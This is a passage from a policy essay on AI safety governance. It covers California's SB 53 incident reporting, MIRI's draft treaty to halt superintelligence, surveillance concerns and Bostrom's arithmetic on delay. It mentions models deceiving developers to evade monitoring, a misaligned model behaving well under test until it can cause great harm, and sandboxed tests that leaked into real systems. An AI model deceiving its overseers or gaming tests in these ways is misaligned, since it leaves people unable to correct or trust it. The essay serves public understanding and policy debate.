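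California's law is the only one of the three that companies already have to follow. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

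- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. Such a risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

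Only the rule about deception covers near misses. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the company does not have to file an incident report. It also does not have to report that a biological-weapons filter was off for eleven months if nobody misused the model. A famine-reporting law with the same gap would have required reports of the deaths in Bengal but not of the price of rice in the months before. New York's shorter deadline will make reports arrive sooner, but companies will have to report more near misses only if the state counts them as critical incidents.

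SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An exaggerated account of a company's monitoring might break that rule, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

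SB 53 exempts companies' incident reports from California's public-records law. The state's emergency office doesn't have to publish annual summaries of them until January 2027, and those will omit company names. Public records therefore don't show how many incidents companies have reported in the law's first year. Officials may already know of a serious problem, but voters and newspapers can't yet judge whether those officials have dealt with it.

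SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can warn managers who can investigate, federal authorities or the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. Coxon worked on training models and was probably not covered, while Robinson had a better claim to be. The special protection would not have covered a post on X by either man. Other California laws protect employees in general when they report illegal conduct, but racing towards superintelligence is legal.

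Audits in Illinois could find problems that no employee has noticed or reported. An auditor who tests a filter once a year should discover if it has been off for eleven months. But annual audits suit an industry that changes slowly, and AI companies release new models every few months. Also, if auditors check only whether a company has followed its own safety framework, a company with a weak framework will pass easily.

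These laws give companies little financial reason to fear being caught. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. For any company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, that is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. Bad publicity, a lawsuit or the loss of a large customer would cost far more, but these depend on the public finding out about the violation.

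The laws may not last in their present form either. Anthropic supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and Amodei says it wanted a stronger version. In 2026, however, it circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. One national standard would be simpler for companies and could be stronger than the state laws. But if Congress replaced the states' rules with weak ones, much of this information might never reach any government.

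### Would voters punish neglect?

India's voters had seen famines, and a government that let one happen could expect their anger. No frontier AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on that scale, so voters have to judge whether a government has been careless from technical reports and experts who disagree. They also have many other reasons to vote for or against it. In Fortune, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. A post with 169 million views may put AI on the political agenda, but voters can't learn from it which candidate would reduce the danger.

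Political pressure to prevent a runaway AI should be stronger than the pressure to prevent some famines, because the AI could kill voters, their children and the executives who built it. When southern Sudanese villagers starved, politicians depended on other people's votes. Hubinger and his colleagues also face the danger they describe. The shared danger has not stopped the companies, because each expects its rivals to continue. People in other countries have even less influence, since they can't vote for the governments that supervise the leading developers.

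Some AI failures give an early warning. In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of four cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated but in which unauthorised activity affected real systems. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny*, notes that the incidents focused the safety debate on practical decisions about testing and oversight. In a letter to Congress, the company blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The company under suspicion was the first to interpret the evidence, which is a good reason to send such incidents to an independent investigator even when they do little damage.

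The most dangerous failure might give no such warning. A misaligned model that recognises tests could behave well until it was capable of doing great harm. Hidden bank debts caught South Korea's voters and journalists by surprise in 1997, but the country could recover from the crash and elect a new president. People might not get a second chance after losing control of a superintelligence. If METR is right that current models are safe mainly because they are weak, people can still learn from the models' mistakes without suffering much harm. Companies and governments should collect reports of near misses now, before the same mistakes become much more harmful.

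The remedy may also require a far greater sacrifice than famine relief. A company that halts work on a leading model could lose its position in the industry, and a government may fear that China would overtake it. Voters have a better chance of winning modest measures such as stronger monitoring, protected reporting channels and outside audits. These would help most with ordinary mistakes and less with a model that can deceive its auditors.

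Anthropic's early-warning threshold could make it easier to assign blame for neglect, as the Famine Codes did in India. But the company writes the threshold itself, decides whether a model has crossed it, and has revised it since its previous risk report. According to the campaigner Nathan Calvin, it has also dropped its earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Bengal's governor also wanted flexibility when he avoided declaring a famine in 1943. A law could have an independent body set the threshold and decide when a model has crossed it, and could require the company to pause further training until its safeguards pass an outside test.

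## A treaty to halt superintelligence

A law that made one company pause would leave its rivals free to continue. Some people therefore want governments to sign a treaty that bans anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. The treaty would limit liberty openly for the sake of AI safety, since governments would publish the limits and send inspectors to enforce them.

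The best-known advocates of such a treaty are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers admit they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. That November, Scher, Abecassis and two other MIRI researchers published a full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each.

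### What the draft forbids

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the draft limits the amount of computation used in training. Developers measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Computation used to train a new model | Rule |
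|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report the run in advance, use only approved methods and get permission from inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

These limits are low. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times the proposed maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

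Governments would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre under constant monitoring. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rules by accident. Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine TSMC needs.

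Controlling chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 in five years, and a model that now takes two years to train on 16 chips would take three days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to prohibit. Member countries would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research.

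### Who would inspect, and for how long

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council in which each has a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present at every training run in the middle band, anywhere in the world, and approve it in writing. Members could also request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council would have to approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites to catch the other cheating.

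Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the data centres of a country trying to build superintelligence, even if it had never signed the treaty.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last for decades, with a review conference every three years. In their commentary, they suggest some conditions for lifting it, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a scientific consensus that the methods work. None of these conditions is in the treaty's articles, and both the American and Chinese governments would have to consent to any amendment. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

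### The politics in late 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. The ban would be permanent (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026), and offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026). The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would require the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

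On the day Sanders presented the bill, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected both a pause and any new structure for global governance (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). President Trump told the UN that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. But he and Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). MIRI expects any treaty to grow out of small steps like this one, with joint declarations and secure channels between officials coming before limits on training.

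### Regulating an activity and suspending political liberty

Governments already forbid people to enrich uranium at home or sell untested medicines, and few would call this authoritarian. A country that banned superintelligence could still hold elections, its opposition could campaign to repeal the ban, and its newspapers could criticize it. Lee's government imprisoned opponents and licensed newspapers, which weakened Singaporeans' means of changing its policies. A ban on large training runs restricts companies and researchers but leaves those means intact.

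The test is whether people living under a restriction can still find out how it is working, argue against it and replace the politicians who support it. The Sanders–Casar bill passes this test, because even a "permanent" ban lasts only until Congress changes the law. The treaty does less well, because American voters could elect a government that wanted to relax the limits and China could still refuse. China's unelected government would also have a say over training runs in Texas. Countries outside the Executive Council could recommend amendments but not vote on them. Arms-control treaties have always reduced voters' control to some extent, and American voters could still choose to leave this one, though leaving would have serious consequences.

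While it lasted, a halt would also preserve people's leverage over their rulers, which they could lose if a single government project built superintelligence in secret. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer the treaty to an unregulated race, but the treaty's own powers could still be misused, and the draft's commentary has only general remedies for this, such as narrow authority, shared control and transparency.

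### When monitoring would cross the line

Counting chips in a data centre reveals almost nothing about anyone's political opinions, but the draft also allows officials to monitor people. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones, track where they are employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while millions or tens of millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing the companies' technical staff about their work would resemble the checks that governments make on nuclear scientists. The draft does not propose monitoring everyone with technical knowledge, which would be mass surveillance, but governments would be tempted to do it if dangerous training ever became possible on ordinary computers.

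The ban on teaching and publishing comes closer to restricting public debate. It has a precedent in American law, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such censorship is constitutional. A rule against publishing a training method need not stop anyone from criticising the treaty, but a critic who thinks the danger is exaggerated may need to discuss what the forbidden methods can and can't do.

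Secrecy about test results is worse. The technical body would test new models to check whether the limits were still right, but it would keep the details secret unless its director thought releasing them might reduce the chance of human extinction. Evidence that AI was safer than feared might never meet that condition. Voters would then have to trust its officials to say whether the treaty was still necessary, and this is where the draft most resembles Lee's position. Giving independent scientists access to the results and the right to publish their conclusions would remove much of the problem.

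Officials could also use the monitoring for other purposes, as those in Zhengzhou did with health codes. An agency that knows where every AI researcher works could harass the ones who criticise the government.

The longer governments wait, the more an effective treaty will have to intrude on private life, because AI keeps improving. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence very much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that once models could automate much of AI research, governments would need more invasive controls on how people use them. METR now considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such automation. Inspectors may soon have to know what people, including journalists and opposition politicians,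 ask AI to do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of such monitoring in 2019. He imagined a world in which some new invention would destroy civilisation by default, and suggested that everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by AI and by officials who could send in the police. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that an aspiring autocrat could easily use this idea, and that Bostrom had dismissed the obvious alternative of not developing the technology. Their objection helps the case for a treaty, because guarding a few thousand data centres is much less intrusive than letting everyone have a dangerous technology and then watching them all.

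### Why famine may be the wrong model

Even if the monitoring stayed within bounds, a supporter of strict control could doubt that elections and a free press do much to prevent an AI catastrophe. Sen's best evidence comes from famines, which recur, are easy to see and can be stopped midway. An AI catastrophe might be new, hidden and final, leaving no later election in which voters could punish those responsible. Covid-19 was also unfamiliar, but governments that responded late could still change their policies.

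The fear of losing office also adds little when the danger is extinction. A president who believes a training run could kill everyone already has a reason to stop it, and one who doesn't believe this will not expect voters to blame him afterwards. Elections can still help by replacing a president who doesn't see the danger with one who does, but only if voters recognise it before it arrives.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on when people notice a mistake. Suppose that a country makes ten important decisions about AI, each with a 10 per cent chance of a serious error. An error does lasting harm unless someone catches it in time. If the decisions are independent,

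chance of escaping lasting harm = (1 − error rate × share of errors missed)¹⁰

In the first comparison, people can correct an error after its effects appear, as with famine. An open system, with a free press and an opposition, catches 80 per cent of errors, and a closed system catches 20 per cent. In the second comparison, people must notice an error before its effects appear to correct it in time, and both systems are much worse at this.

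| Situation | System | Error rate | Errors caught | Chance of escaping lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction afterwards is possible | Open | 10% | 80% | 82% |
| | Closed | 10% | 20% | 43% |
| Only correction beforehand helps | Open | 10% | 30% | 48% |
| | Closed | 10% | 10% | 39% |
| The same, but openness causes more errors | Open | 13% | 30% | 39% |

The open system's lead shrinks from 39 percentage points to 9 when errors are final. In the last row, openness also causes some errors, for instance because thieves learn from published research or competing companies rush. If this raises the open system's error rate from 10 per cent to 13, its advantage disappears. When people can correct errors afterwards, the rate would have to reach 40 per cent before the open system did as badly as the closed one. The case for openness is therefore much more fragile for final disasters than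 for famines, but the example doesn't suggest that secrecy makes people safe, since a closed system still has a 61 per cent chance of disaster.

Reducing the number of dangerous decisions helps more than either system does. Cutting them from ten to five raises the chance of escape from 39 to 62 per cent, both for the closed system and for the open one in the last row. A ban on superintelligence works this way, and it doesn't require a government to silence anyone.

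### Near misses and democratic judgement

Many disasters give some warning. If companies have to report near misses, and employees can safely report what their managers hide, an open society can catch more errors beforehand. In the last row of the example, raising the share of errors the open system catches beforehand from 30 to 50 per cent would lift its chance of escape from 39 to 51 per cent. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers more strongly than California's law does. It would cover anyone with relevant evidence, including suppliers and relatives who help. It would also cancel any contract that forbids them to speak and offer them asylum abroad.

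MIRI lists a near miss among the events that could persuade governments to adopt a treaty. A near miss that stays secret might persuade a few officials, but it can't produce the public demand that would make politicians act. But a system that behaved well until it could win would give people no near misses to report.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that democratic scrutiny improves judgement about extreme risks. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a mathematical model and computer simulations to show that a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a less varied group whose members are individually more accurate. The political theorist Hélène Landemore built on this work to argue that inclusive democracies will, on average, make better choices than a wise few. Specialists in extreme risk come from a narrow range of backgrounds, so they may share mistakes that outsiders would notice.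 But Hong and Page's result depends on people recognising a better answer once somebody has found it, and even specialists disagree about which answers are better when the subject is superintelligence.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that voters act as a fail-safe, because people who might die in a catastrophe are unlikely to accept a plan that risks one. They cite surveys that find little public support for using nuclear weapons, citizens' assemblies that have recommended far-reaching measures against climate change, and the absence of famines in democracies. The famine evidence can't answer the objection that famine is a poor guide. The nuclear example is more relevant because a nuclear war could also be final. The nuclear threat led the United States to give one person the power to launch the weapons, and to impose secrecy that may have done little to stop their spread. Presidents have not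 used that power since 1945, but voters had little say in creating it.

They also warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by seizing emergency powers. In one study of natural disasters, more people died where the executive used more of these powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. Badly run governments may be more likely to use them, so the study doesn't prove that the powers caused deaths, but it does count against assuming that they save lives.

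People who think the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops would expect it to be too cautious about AI as well. If superintelligence could kill everyone, too much caution is safer than too little, but it still has a downside, because AI might also cure diseases.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to measure the harm from delay. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and eventually dying of the disease. Like deaths from chronic hunger in India, the deaths caused by delay would be scattered and familiar, so newspapers would rarely blame the treaty for them.

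Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a probability *x* that it kills everybody, then increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

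The choice is usually when to launch superintelligence, and waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is short when the initial risk is low, and typically less than ten years unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research advances very fast, and nearly useless if it advances very slowly.

On his starting figures, people have an average of 40 years left, which means roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. About 40 per cent of people alive today would therefore die during a 20-year halt (1 − 0.975²⁰). Even if the halt removed all danger from AI, it would lengthen these people's lives on average only if the risk of launching now were above 40 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, the longest halt worthwhile by this measure would be about four years. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster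 is almost certain, so they could accept this arithmetic and still want a long treaty. Scher and colleagues, who call even a 10 per cent risk unacceptable, could not justify decades of delay in this way unless they thought the true risk was much higher.

They could instead reject Bostrom's measure, which deliberately counts only people who are already alive. He notes that his earlier work found that very long delays can be right if future generations count too. He also assumes that whoever controls superintelligence will share its medical benefits with everyone, which is a generous version of the motive premise. And while a heart patient chooses whether to have an operation, most of the eight billion people affected by a company's launch of superintelligence would never have agreed to it.

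Bostrom accepts some pauses but warns that a badly implemented one could do more harm than good. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before anyone has trained a dangerous system. A late pause would waste less time, but it would depend on people holding back when they already had the system and could gain enormous power by using it.
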